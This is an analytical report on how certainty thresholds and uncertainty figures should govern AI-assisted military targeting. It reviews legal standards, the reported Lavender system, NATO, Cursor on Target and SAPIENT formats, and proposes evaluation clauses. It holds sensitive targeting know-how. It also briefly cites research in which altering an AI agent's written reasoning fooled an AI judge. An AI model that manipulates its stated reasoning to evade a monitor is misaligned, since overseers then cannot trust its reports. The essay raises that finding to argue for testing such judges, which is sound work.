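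Haque illustrates this with three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat, a soldier must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents before attacking. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, the soldier need only be "reasonably confident" that they are, and if they seem about to attack many more, the soldier need only "reasonably believe" it. Haque's demand for enough evidence is a problem for Reed's single percentage, which doesn't show how much evidence it is based on.

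Geoffrey Corn, another law professor, makes the proposal closest to Reed's classes of action. He borrows standards from US constitutional law on searches and seizures. Attacking enemy soldiers and equipment would require only reasonable suspicion, attacking objects normally used by civilians would require probable cause, and attacking civilians taking part in hostilities would require a preponderance of the evidence. Schmitt and Schauss think their own balancing follows the law's case-by-case approach better than either alternative. But all of these scholars let the required certainty vary with the target and with the consequences of a mistake.

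### Consistency against completeness

The best reasons to use numbers anyway are that they make decisions more consistent and easier to review later. One officer may take "reasonable certainty" to mean 70% and another 95%, and neither may ever find out. If both aim to minimise expected harm, the first treats a mistaken strike as a little more than twice as bad as a missed target, and the second treats it as 19 times as bad. A written minimum would reveal that disagreement before anyone fires.

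Reviewers could also compare the certainty figures with the number of mistaken strikes. If 500 strikes all passed a 95% minimum and the figures were calibrated, about 25 or fewer should have hit the wrong target. If investigators found 80 mistakes, they would know that something was wrong with the figures or with how people used them. Reviewers cannot audit "good faith" in this way. Counting mistakes would be difficult, however, because investigators often cannot establish who or what a strike hit.

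The best reason against numbers is that a score answers a narrower question than the law asks. Wolf divides AI-supported targeting into stages. Somebody decides which class of people or objects is lawful to attack, then chooses a method and a set of features for sorting potential targets. The system sorts them, and somebody locates the ones it selects. A classifier's score describes only the sorting, while doubt can arise at any stage:

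- *Who is targetable.* Schmitt and Schauss regard any member of an organised armed group as a lawful target, apart from medical and religious personnel. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) limits this to members with a continuous combat function. A 95% chance of membership might satisfy the first test and say almost nothing about the second.
- *When.* Civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A model may recognise that a man is digging beside a road without indicating whether he is burying a bomb.
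- *What for.* Destroying an object must offer a definite military advantage. An image of a remote bridge does not show whether its loss would hinder the enemy.

The Minab strike, which relied on an outdated record, is another case. The Manual's list of precautions would have been more relevant there than a certainty score, because it includes reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals.

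Developers could try to estimate some of these doubts, but they would need many past cases with known answers. Dorsey (2025) also argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* that commanders must take every available precaution before and during any weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. A calculation therefore can't replace precautions they haven't taken.

### Reported use of scores in Gaza

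The most detailed public account of a score threshold in targeting is an April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine* about an Israeli system called Lavender. As Wolf summarises it, Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and listed anyone above a set threshold as a suspected operative of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. An operator then reportedly checked only that the person was male, because the armed groups had no known female operatives. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when a listed man got home, and an attack followed.

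The Israeli military disputes this account. It replied that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which people verify targets as they would without AI. Wolf stresses that the article's factual basis is contested, and uses the two systems as an illustration without implying that Israel used them as reported.

Whether a certainty threshold authorises an attack depends on what people do after a name passes it. If the article is right, passing the threshold was nearly enough to authorise an attack. Suppose a list of 1,000 names contained 100 civilians, 10 of them women. Checking each person's sex would remove the 10 women but leave the 90 civilian men. If the Israeli account is right, passing the threshold only opened an inquiry, and the threshold's level mainly determined how many cases analysts had to examine.

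A rating from 1 to 100 is not a probability unless somebody has checked it against outcomes among Gaza's residents, most of whom are civilians.

### When the demand for targets sets the threshold

A commander can also decide how many targets are needed and then choose a threshold that yields that many. The invented figures below describe a system with perfectly calibrated scores.

| Minimum score | People listed | Civilians among them | Share of civilians |
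|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 90% | 2,000 | 110 | 6% |
| 80% | 4,000 | 410 | 10% |
| 70% | 8,000 | 1,410 | 18% |

Suppose the headquarters wants 8,000 names and therefore lowers the minimum from 80% to 70%. A staff officer could report that the share of civilians has risen from 10% to 18%, but this understates the change, because 1,000 of the 4,000 people added (25%) are civilians. The new minimum also implies that killing a civilian by mistake is only a little more than twice as bad as missing a fighter, and nobody at the headquarters may have considered or approved that ratio.

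This problem arises even when every score is right, though miscalibrated scores would make the result worse. Commanders and their lawyers could guard against it by recording how they weigh the two kinds of mistake before they see how many targets each minimum score would produce. They would then need a reason other than a shortage of targets to lower the minimum later.

### Who answers for the figure

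Reed intends responsibility to stay with commanders and operators, at the lowest possible level. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* likewise argues that people must answer for mistakes that harm civilians, even if no human explicitly decided on the strike. In practice, a threshold spreads the decision among several people, so each can blame the others after a mistake. The commander who sets the minimum has not seen the target, and the developer whose model produces the score does not know the mission. The operator sees the target and knows the mission, but may feel entitled to proceed because the score meets the minimum.

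Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that human approval of targets could become "a mere formality". The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* warns of a "human rubber stamp", someone who attacks solely because of a system's output. The ICRC accepts that such systems can help to protect civilians, for instance by recognising protective emblems, but insists that humans must decide whether an attack is lawful. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, so under its proposal no level of certainty would allow a machine to attack a person by itself.

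Some lawyers instead read Article 57 as prescribing an analysis that a machine may one day carry out as well as a person can. Even if they are right, that analysis involves much more than checking whether a score exceeds a minimum.

For systems with a human operator, one answer is the Manual's requirement of an honest belief. An operator who sees children climbing out of the "launcher" no longer believes it is a lawful target, and a score of 98% does not excuse firing. In another instalment of Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the legal scholar Bill Boothby tentatively suggests that good faith also binds those who procure, test and develop automated systems. On this view, an official who approved an untested score as the basis for a threshold would share responsibility for the result.

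### What to leave to commanders and lawyers

For the use of force, a certainty threshold is much easier to defend as a veto than as permission. A score below the minimum can stop a machine from acting or send the case to a person, but exceeding the minimum satisfies only one of the conditions for using force. The veto also needs an exception, because the law may allow more doubt when troops are under fire than when a drone can circle for an hour. A named commander could waive the minimum in urgent cases and record why.

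A technical standard should therefore make thresholds possible without setting them. It can require each probability to refer to something testers can check, such as "this vehicle is a missile launcher", and rule out a score for "lawful target". Commanders and their lawyers would decide which classes of target are lawful, how to weigh a mistaken strike against a missed one, whether another check is feasible, and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

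Under Reed's mechanism, a calibrated score above the minimum can reasonably be enough on its own to authorise the machine to act where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, as in the space catalogue.

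## What existing standards already require

A technical standard that lets commanders set thresholds still has to define the numbers those thresholds apply to. Armed forces have worked on such definitions for about forty years and have made more progress in defining uncertainty about position than about identity.

### NATO's 95%

In April 1986, NATO issued the second edition of STANAG 4278, an agreement on how its members state the accuracy of navigation systems. Broughton's *Standardization Within NATO on the Method of Expressing Navigation Accuracies* reproduces the text and lists twelve members, including the United States and Britain, that had ratified it without reservations.

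Before the NATO agreement, "accurate to 10 metres" could mean that 10 metres was the radius of a circle containing half of all position fixes, the radius of one containing 63% of them, or one standard deviation along each axis, which gives a circle containing 39%. NATO chose the radius of the circle that contains 95% of the results of a large number of trials. It considered 50% measures usually adequate for judging whether a mission would succeed, but wanted a single figure that was also high enough for safety.

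The agreement requires more than the figure itself. A statement of accuracy also has to give:

- the number of dimensions it covers
- the size and direction of any bias
- any significant departure from a bell curve
- the effect of errors in the data that the system takes in

The agreement illustrates the last item with Transit, an early satellite-navigation system whose receivers needed their own velocity as an input. In the example, each metre per second of velocity error adds 0.1 nautical miles of position error, and the velocity source is accurate to 3 metres per second in 95% of cases. A user can calculate that velocity errors shift the position by up to 0.3 nautical miles, about 560 metres, in 95% of cases. The 0.1 is one of the derivatives in the propagation formula, and Reed's metadata would not supply those derivatives.

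NATO's agreement is careful, but it expresses accuracy in two ways that readers could confuse. The position figure is a distance from the centre, so 10 metres means up to 10 metres in any direction. The annex, however, defines speed accuracy as the full width of the range. With an accuracy of 2 km/h, a vehicle with an indicated speed of 100 km/h is travelling at between 99 and 101 km/h, not between 98 and 102.

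A member has implemented the agreement once it has issued national instructions to use these measures in NATO documents. The agreement does not require anyone to confirm the 95% figure for a particular system, although a tester could, because it refers to trials that can be counted. The annex also warns that evaluators often "edit" field data to remove outliers, which they attribute to dud weapons or electronic failures. Figures from edited data understate large errors. An AI evaluator who drops strange images from a test set would make the same mistake.

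NATO's figure describes how a system performs on average and doesn't have to accompany each position the system reports. A later American message format attaches a figure to every position, which makes it the closest precedent for Reed's rule.

### Cursor on Target

Cursor on Target is a short message that systems exchange to report what an object is, where it is and when the information is valid. Butler (2005) explains in *The Developer's Guide to Cursor on Target* that he conceived it in 2002 at the research organisation MITRE, based on the realisation that information from unrelated military communities often has a very similar structure. MITRE's *After Action Report* on a 2014 users' meeting reports that more than 300 systems used it in operations.

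Every message has to describe an upright cylinder around the object, with the radius in a field called "ce" and half the height in one called "le". Butler made both fields compulsory because he considered coordinates nearly useless without an error bound.

Butler writes that most systems did not know the error tolerances the rule required and were "offended when we demand them". For these systems he provided a code, 9999999 metres, reasoning that any position near the Earth is correct to within 10,000 kilometres. The code is still in use. A sample message in DFPC-COE's *node CoT*, a software library, gives a horizontal error of 9.9 metres and a vertical error of 9999999.0. *CoTMessage*, from Meshtastic, a project that builds software for radio networks, sets both error fields to "unknown" unless a program supplies a value. Nobody appears to have published how often systems send the code.

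Making the field compulsory therefore did not make developers measure their errors. The code was still sensible, because without it many developers would probably have invented a number. Conveniently, software that gives uncertain positions less weight will practically ignore one marked 9999999, but it will also ignore an excellent satellite fix from a device whose developer never filled in the field.

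### Five readings of 10 metres

Where developers do supply a number, its meaning is unclear. Butler's cylinder encloses the whole object with "1-sigma certainty", and its radius, "ce", is the object's radius plus the position error. A water tank with a radius of 1 metre and a position error of half a metre gets a "ce" of 1.5. This simplifies programming, since very little code is needed to check whether two cylinders overlap. However, a "ce" of 30 metres could describe a large building in a precisely known place or a motorcycle that might be almost 30 metres from its reported position. Butler had never seen a system that needed to separate size from position error, but someone choosing a weapon would need to.

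Later documents disagree with Butler and with each other:

- Kristan, Hamalainen and colleagues (2009), in *Cursor-on-Target Message Router User’s Guide*, allow each field to hold either a one-sigma error or the extent of an area.
- NIEM's *mo:WGS84LocationCylinder*, a definition from a US data model for exchanging information, gives the same choice and equates one sigma with a probability of about 0.67.
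- *CoT messages*, the documentation for an open-source server, treats the fields as 95% figures.
- Haivision's *Sensor Point of Interest (SPI) Message* describes a video encoder that fills "le" from an estimate at the 90% level.

The table shows how much the choice matters for a field that contains "10 metres". It assumes that errors in the two horizontal directions are independent, follow a bell curve and have the same spread.

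| Reading of "10 metres" | Document | Distance that contains the true position in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation in each horizontal direction | A strict reading of Butler | 24 m |
| A circle that contains 67% of cases | NIEM | 16 m |
| A height error that covers 90% of cases | Haivision | 12 m |
| A circle that contains 95% of cases | *CoT messages* | 10 m |
| The object's own extent | Kristan and colleagues, NIEM | Unknown |

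If the sender means one standard deviation and the receiver assumes 95%, the receiver will expect 5 positions in 100 to fall outside the circle, when the real number is 61.

NIEM's definition is meant to give many systems a shared meaning, but it also contains two mathematical errors that are easy to make. It states that a cylinder with twice the volume represents two sigma, but doubling both the radius and the height makes the volume eight times as large. And a cylinder of one standard deviation in each of the three directions contains the true position only 27% of the time, not 67%.

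### Putting positions on maps

Using different confidence levels does little harm if each figure is labelled with its level, because readers need the level to convert and combine figures. Navulur and Abrams (2021), in *Standardizing a Framework for Spatial and Spectral Error Propagation*, note that a US military mapping standard of 1991 uses 90% circles, while the satellite-navigation community uses 95%. If errors follow a bell curve, the 95% radius is only 14% larger than the 90% radius. Suppose a phone's position is good to 5 metres at the 95% level, and the image map beneath it is good to 3 metres at the 90% level. The map's figure converts to 3.4 metres at 95%. If the two errors are independent, the combined figure is √(5² + 3.4²), or 6.1 metres, at 95%.

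Navulur and Abrams want the Open Geospatial Consortium, an international standards organisation, to develop a common framework for errors in location, colour and time. Their paper is a proposal for discussion and recommends technical studies before any standard. One obstacle is the amount of data, because existing methods often calculate errors for each pixel, which they consider largely impractical for operational processing. Three two-byte error values per pixel would add 60 megabytes to an image of ten million pixels. They suggest giving one figure to each region of similar quality instead. Reed's requirement for metadata on each piece of data would need a similar compromise, because "a piece of data" could be an image or a pixel.

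They also report that no phone maker has published how it calculates its position errors, so users have to trust the circle they see on the map.

### Confidence in a detection

Butler deliberately left a confidence figure for identity out of Cursor on Target. He gave the example of a tree outside his office. He was 98% certain it was a tree, 90% certain it was an oak and 70% certain it was a red oak, so a single confidence figure for "red oak" would mislead a reader who only needed to know whether it was a tree. He expected to add a separate set of confidence fields if anyone needed them, but as of 2005 nobody had needed them.

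Military video metadata has had confidence fields for years. MISB ST 0903, which includes the "Target Confidence Level" field, has separate confidence fields for a tracker and for an object's class, according to ImpleoTV's list. It can also describe the algorithms and label sets that produced the results, which could help a receiver tell one supplier's figures from another's.

The format carries more authority than Cursor on Target. The Motion Imagery Standards Board maintains it for the Pentagon, the US intelligence agencies and NATO, and describes its standards as binding technical policy that helps officials decide whether to accept a vendor's product. The board also runs a conformance programme, with a tool that tests video files and their metadata.

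Conformance here mainly concerns the format. ImpleoTV's *MISB ST 0903 General Info* lists what one commercial inspection tool checks: whether the data decode properly, whether any tags are unknown or duplicated, and whether counts and references agree. None of the listed checks compares a confidence with what was actually on the road, so a file that labelled every fuel truck a missile launcher with 99% confidence could pass.

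### Must two suppliers' 80% mean the same thing?

The British interface SAPIENT comes closest to answering this. It connects sensors such as cameras and radars to a module that combines their detections and assigns tasks to the sensors, for instance to protect a base against drones. *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) sets out version 7 for Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory.

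They define detection confidence as the probability, from 0 to 1, that the sensor has detected a real object, and classification confidence as the probability that the object belongs to a given class. Each sub-class can have its own figure, which solves Butler's problem with the oak. When a sensor joins the network, it can declare whether it gives a confidence for every class or only for the most likely one. A user who wants to know how much more likely a drone is than a bird needs a confidence for every class.

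By these definitions, two suppliers' 80% should mean the same thing. In practice they need not, for three reasons.

First, SAPIENT's definitions don't include a test. A supplier can put a raw softmax score in the confidence field, and the receiving module can't distinguish it from a probability that has been checked against outcomes. The module can still set a sensor to report only objects above a chosen confidence, so SAPIENT already supports thresholds on numbers that may never have been checked.

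Second, a probability depends on how common each kind of object is, as with the launchers on the road. Suppose supplier A correctly calibrated its sensor at a site where half the objects were drones and half were birds, and supplier B correctly calibrated its sensor at a site where one object in ten was a drone. If both sensors are then used at a base where one object in ten is a drone, 80% of the objects to which B's sensor assigns an 80% probability of being a drone will be drones, but only 31% of those to which A's sensor assigns the same probability.

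Third, the definitions leave it unclear how the two confidences combine. A sensor might report a detection confidence of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.7 for "drone". The chance that a drone is there is then 56% if the 0.7 assumes that the object is real, or 70% if it already allows for a false detection.

SAPIENT's location errors are less well defined. A message may include an error in metres for each coordinate, but the field's definition doesn't specify a confidence level. It also describes the error in a bearing in metres, although a bearing is an angle. Suppliers can declare at registration what type of error they report, for example a standard deviation that grows with range, but this declaration is optional, as are all the confidence and error fields.

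Missing values can also be ambiguous. A supplier may omit an optional field to show that the value is not available, but the binary format that version 7 adopted to shrink messages also drops zeros, as Marshall and colleagues warn developers. A missing location error could therefore mean either that the error is unknown or that the supplier claims it is zero. Cursor on Target avoids this ambiguity by using 9999999 for an unknown error.

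Other parts of the interface are better than anything in Reed's proposal:

- A combined detection can list the separate detections behind it, so a receiver has a chance of noticing that two reports came from one camera.
- A sensor can report its probability of detection and its false alarm rate. The first gives some idea of how much it misses.
- A sensor can warn that rain or darkness has degraded its performance, provided that it recognises the problem.

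### Words and grades for intelligence

Intelligence agencies face the same question of shared meaning with human judgements. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for US analysts, requires them to express and explain the uncertainty in their major judgements. *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* proposes holding AI outputs to the same standards and gives these ranges for the usual phrases:

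| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote, no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

An agency could check its analysts against this scale by counting how many of the events they called "likely" happened. The scale only partly fits Reed's space catalogue. Her 95% minimum is where "almost certain" starts, but her 75% minimum falls inside "likely".

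The same paper suggests a standard sentence for AI outputs that gives the probability of a result and its sources, followed by a percentage for confidence in the judgement. The second percentage is much harder to check. An evaluator can compare a stated 70% with outcomes, but if the system adds that it is 90% confident in the 70%, it is unclear what the evaluator should count. Analysts base this kind of confidence on their experience and on the quality and quantity of their sources. It would be more useful to state how much evidence supports the probability, as in the earlier comparison between 8 past convoys and 998.

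NATO grades each intelligence report with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a separate number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. F and 6 mean that there is no basis for a judgement, which distinguishes an unknown source from an unreliable one. The grades are ordered categories, not frequencies, so software that converted "B2" into 80% would add precision that the person who graded the report never supplied.

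### What AI standards could add

NATO agreed decades ago on what uncertainty figures for positions mean. The problem is later formats that neither adopted that meaning nor labelled their figures. SAPIENT shows that a shared definition for detections can fit in one sentence. The larger gap is verification, because none of these position and detection formats requires suppliers to show that their stated figures match what happens in use.

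Recording how a supplier obtained a confidence figure would be a modest first step, and weather services already have a way to do it. A code table listed by EUMETSAT, Europe's weather-satellite agency, has an entry for the "method of derivation of percentage confidence". A similar field in military video could distinguish raw scores from calibrated probabilities, but someone would still have to test whether the label was correct.

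Civilian AI standards may eventually supply tests for quantified uncertainty. The proposal BSI posted calls for criteria that an outsider can verify, but the resulting project, ISO/IEC TS 25223, was still at its first registered stage in mid-2026. Germany already has a specification on uncertainty quantification in machine learning, DIN SPEC 92005, and the European Defence Agency's 2025 papers on trustworthy AI include entries on the subject. A civilian specification would bind a military supplier only if a contract or regulation required it.

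## What a standard would have to specify

The position and detection formats now in use define many of their figures but don't require suppliers to prove them. A standard that did both would need clauses on scope, meaning, propagation, evaluation, communication and upkeep. The draft clauses quoted below are a synthesis, and no standards body has published them. The text names the source of any requirement or finding taken from an existing work. The figures in the drone examples are invented.

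### Scope

> Every output that a person or another system can act on must carry an uncertainty entry. The contract must list the outputs that need a tested figure. Any other output may carry the entry "not assessed".

This keeps Reed's uncertainty field for every output but does not require a figure in each one. Adding the field takes very little work, whereas labelling the test images for one classifier could take an analyst 1,000 hours. The F-16 fault-code reader could report "not assessed", which would still indicate that a later model should not treat its readings as certain. A label that could lead to a strike would need a tested figure. Richards, Bow and Bray (2003), in *An informative confidence metric for ATR*, similarly wanted software that recognises targets in radar images to give a measure of reliability with every declaration. They thought that researchers had generally overlooked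 this need.

Without a list in the contract, the contractor would choose which outputs to cover. It could report a well-tested figure for the detector and leave out the database match.

For a model that writes text, the contract also has to define what counts as one output. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) notes that a confidence score can describe a fragment of a word, a phrase or the whole text. The most useful unit for a commander is a single claim that somebody can check. Suppose a model summarises the drone's video: "A missile launcher is parked near the bridge. It arrived this morning and should be struck before dark." This contains three claims and a recommendation, which gets no probability because it is neither true nor false. If the model is 95% likely to be right about the launcher, 90% about its location and 60% about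 its arrival time, the chance that all three claims are right is between 45% and 60%. A single figure for the whole summary would not show which claim is weak.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) provides some evidence for this choice. It found that scoring separate claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. But somebody has to split the text and judge each claim, and if an AI model does this, it needs testing too. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which changing an AI agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised an AI judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

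### Meaning

Each figure must come with a definition of the event or quantity it describes, in terms that a tester can check. It must be a probability, an interval, a set of labels, or "not assessed". Intervals and sets must come with their coverage, and probabilities with the assumed mix of labels.

The scores that Berenbeim and colleagues propose show why the first sentence is needed. The vehicle described earlier, with an 80% probability of being a launcher, has a "certainty" of 65% and a "doubt" (one divided by the certainty) of about 1.5. All three numbers come from the same output, and a receiver given only one of them can't tell which it is. A shared definition also helps when a unit changes supplier. Calibrated confidence values let people interpret a new system's results much as they did the old one's, according to an article in Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine.

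For positions, the standard could adopt NATO's circle that contains 95% of results. For labels, it has to require each report to include the assumed mix of objects, so that a receiver with better intelligence about the road can correct the figure.

### Propagation

A standard must require each figure to come with its source, the time of the observation, the model version and the conditions under which the model was tested. It must also require a label showing whether the content is an observation or an inference, and a list of any sources the figure shares with other figures.

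Reed requires the metadata to follow the data through every later use, but she doesn't separate observations from inferences. Richard and colleagues show why the separation matters with an invented example of an AI agent that maintains a picture of the battlefield from one watch to the next. The relieving officer inherits the agent's earlier conclusions along with the sensor reports and can't tell them apart. The system has to label each item as an observation or an inference when it creates it, and Richard and colleagues suggest that few deployed systems do.

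The list of shared sources stops software from counting one camera twice. The record should also include the correlation between two errors if testers have measured it, and otherwise mark it "unknown". When the correlation is unknown, receiving software can use a bound that doesn't depend on it. For example, suppose two classifiers each produce sets of labels that miss the true label at most 5% of the time. If the software keeps only the labels in both sets, it will miss the true label at most 10% of the time, however the classifiers' errors are related. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) proves the general rule that the combined miss rate is at most the sum of the two miss rates.

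A system may drop the uncertainty figure for an intermediate result only if testers have measured the reliability of the whole chain, no other system uses that result, and an investigator can recover it from a log. Much of the record changes only when the model does, so a system can send that part once and then refer to it by a code. Sending a full 1,000-byte record for each of ten vehicles ten times a second would take 800 kilobits per second. Cutting each record to 40 bytes, including the code, would reduce that to 32 kilobits per second.

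### Evaluation

An independent evaluator must test the figures on cases the developer has never seen. The evaluator must report calibration error, the Brier score, coverage, how well the system detects unfamiliar inputs, and the error rate at several levels of abstention, with separate results for each group the contract names.

The requirements for independence and unseen cases come from Brown and colleagues, who warn that a buyer who scores models on known test data may choose one that has memorised the data. The rest of the clause requires several measures because each can miss a fault that another would catch.

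*Calibration error* depends on how the evaluator sorts outputs into bands. Suppose a system marks 100 outputs as 85% likely to be right, and 95 of them are right. It marks another 100 as 95% likely to be right, and 85 of them are. If the evaluator puts each group in its own band, the calibration error is 10 percentage points. If both groups go into a single band from 80% to 100%, the error is zero, because the average stated probability is 90% and 180 of the 200 outputs, also 90%, are right.

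Using too many bands can overstate the error, because chance produces gaps in bands with few cases. If an evaluator tested the perfectly calibrated classifier A on 1,000 new vehicles and used ten bands, the measured error would average about 3 percentage points. A would fail a contract limit of 3 points more than half the time. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) confirms that the usual measure can overstate the true error, and that the best number of bands depends on the number of test cases.

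*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) scored the same confidences under five banding rules and got errors between 13.3 and 15.6 points. The model would have met a contract limit of 14.5 points under three rules and exceeded it under two. But all five rules ranked the model and two corrected versions in the same order, so the choice of bands matters less for comparing suppliers than for enforcing a fixed limit. The standard should specify the bands before the test.

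A tracker produces a position instead of a label, so the evaluator needs a different check. For each vehicle, the evaluator notes the percentile of the stated distribution at which the true position along the road fell. If the distributions are right, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, derives the largest number of bands that still lets a test detect a given unevenness:

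N = n²ε⁴ / 8z²

Here n is the number of test cases, and ε is the area between the true curve and a flat one. The value of z depends on the accepted risk of a wrong verdict, and is 1.645 when the chances of a false alarm and a miss add up to 10%. With an ε of 0.127, the limit is 303 bands for 5,000 cases and 75 for half as many. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) found that measures for such outputs can also give conflicting results on whether a correction has helped, so the contract should name one measure in advance.

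The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the vehicle is a launcher and 0 if it isn't. It doesn't require grouping predictions into bands. Suppose the classifier gives four vehicles launcher probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 20%, and only the first two are launchers. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49 and 0.04, so the score is 0.145.

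It is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that a supplier gets the best score on average by reporting the true probability. If a vehicle has a 70% chance of being a launcher, reporting 70% gives an expected score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Exaggerating to 90% or hedging at 50% would both give 0.25, which is worse.

The Brier score also measures more than calibration, as *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) notes, and it depends heavily on the mix of cases. On a road where 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, software that marked every vehicle 1% would score 0.0099. That is far better than classifier A's 0.17 on its own test, although the software does not distinguish one vehicle from another. The contract should therefore set the required score relative to the score from marking every vehicle in the same test with the base rate. By this measure, A improves on the base rate by 33%,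 the overconfident classifier B by 20%, and classifier C, which marks every vehicle 50%, by 0%.

A standard would have to require a *coverage* result for each group, because a good average can hide poor coverage in one of them. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses for skin lesions met their overall coverage target by covering ordinary moles too often and every other class, including melanoma, too rarely. Overall calibration error can hide the same fault. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found much higher calibration error for the presence of a medical condition than for its absence, whatever the number of bands. In the drone's case, the trucks could make the average look good while the figures for launchers were wrong.

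Coverage is hard to measure reliably in small groups. If 20 groups each have a true coverage of 90% and the evaluator tests 50 vehicles in each, the worst group will typically show about 82% by chance. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that comparing groups takes many samples in each, and that searching for the worst-covered region makes coverage look worse than it is when data are scarce. The contract should name a few important groups, such as vehicles under netting, and pay for enough test cases in each.

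For *unfamiliar inputs*, the contract has to limit false alarms as well as measure how often the system flags vehicle types left out of its training data. Suppose the software flags 80% of unfamiliar vehicles and 5% of familiar ones. If 10 vehicles in 1,000 are unfamiliar, it will raise about 58 flags, of which only 8 will be for unfamiliar vehicles.

*Abstention* lowers the error rate but gives people more work. The table assumes that each classifier answers its most confident cases first.

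| Share of vehicles answered | Error rate, classifier A | Error rate, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 15% | 22% |
| 40% | 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 5% | 14% |

The evaluator should report the whole curve and let commanders choose a point on it. Darling and colleagues found that their drone detector was less likely to be right when its uncertainty was high, but they leave open how high the uncertainty should be before it refuses to decide or alerts someone. Any rule for automatic action should also limit each serious kind of error separately. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes this for software that reads financial documents. A document goes through automatically only if its score passes a threshold and each kind of critical error, such as a wrong amount, stayed within its own limit in testing.

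### How many test cases

> The evaluator must support any claim about a minimum success rate with 95% confidence, and must count independent cases.

If the system makes no errors in the test, the number of trials needed is

N = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p),

where c is the confidence and p is the failure rate that the test has to rule out. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, use this formula for software that estimates shoppers' ages. For "at least 95% correct" it gives 58.4, so 59 trials are enough. A system that was right only 95% of the time would get 59 in a row right less than 5% of the time.

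A test can also allow a few errors if it is larger. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, an Army Research Laboratory report, sets out the method, which gives these numbers at 95% confidence:

| Claim | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% correct | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% correct | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| At least 99.9% correct | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

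The larger tests are less likely to fail a good system. A system that is right 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without an error, but an 87% chance of making no more than two errors in 124.

These tests establish a minimum success rate, not calibration. If a contractor's outputs marked 95% are right exactly 95% of the time, as they should be, they will fail the 59-trial test about 95% of the time. To check calibration, the evaluator must compare the stated and observed rates, which takes many more cases.

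Even small samples are hard to collect when the target is rare. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, a drone has to film about 5,900 vehicles to find 59 launchers, and about 29,900 to find 299. Testers can stage launchers instead, but launchers will then make up a larger share of vehicles in the test than in the field.

Rare failures are harder to assess, because a test with no mistakes shows little about them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of an evaluator who thinks it equally likely that the software mislabels 1 truck in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. After 520 trucks with no mistake, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. Strong evidence can take far more data. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) uses 100,000 images, and allows fewer than 149 misses, to show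 with 99.99% confidence that software misses no more than 1 stop sign in 500. Even then, the result holds only for public streets in Germany.

Correlated cases shrink a test further. When each independent unit supplies m records whose results have a correlation of ρ, N records are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) applies this to 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 per recording, with a correlation of 0.6. They are worth about 48. By the same formula, 600 correctly labelled video frames of 30 trucks wouldn't support a claim of 95%, which needs 59.

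A dataset's effective size also depends on what is being estimated. In a document collection examined in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026), 1,000 records were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for estimating the median score and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Clustering also makes conformal prediction less dependable. In Noonan's simulation with 200 calibration cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation of true coverage across calibration sets was 2.1 percentage points when the cases were independent and 4.1 points when they came in groups of four identical cases. The simplest safe rule is to count vehicles or flights instead of frames.

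### Communication

> A display of uncertainty may enter service only after a trial with its intended users shows that they make better decisions with it than without it.

This clause would require the user trials that Reed suggests. She cites an analysis in which showing uncertainty to operators of uncrewed vehicles improved the joint performance of people and AI. But the best evidence for changing confidence displays comes from pilots, so the designs below are only starting points for trials.

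| User | Display | What the trial should count |
|---|---|---|
| Drone operator | The labels still possible, and a warning outside tested conditions | Wrong labels rejected, right labels rejected, time taken |
| Commander | The expected number of errors in a target list, and every step marked "not assessed" | Wrong targets approved |
| Image analyst | The full record, outputs ranked by confidence, and a random sample of confident ones | Errors found per hour |

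Without this clause, a contractor could meet the rest of the standard by filling a screen with accurate percentages that nobody has time to read.

### Upkeep

Every uncertainty figure must have an expiry date. The figure expires earlier if the model, the sensor or the place of use changes, or if monitoring shows more errors than the figure allows. A system must not send a number when the uncertainty is unknown.

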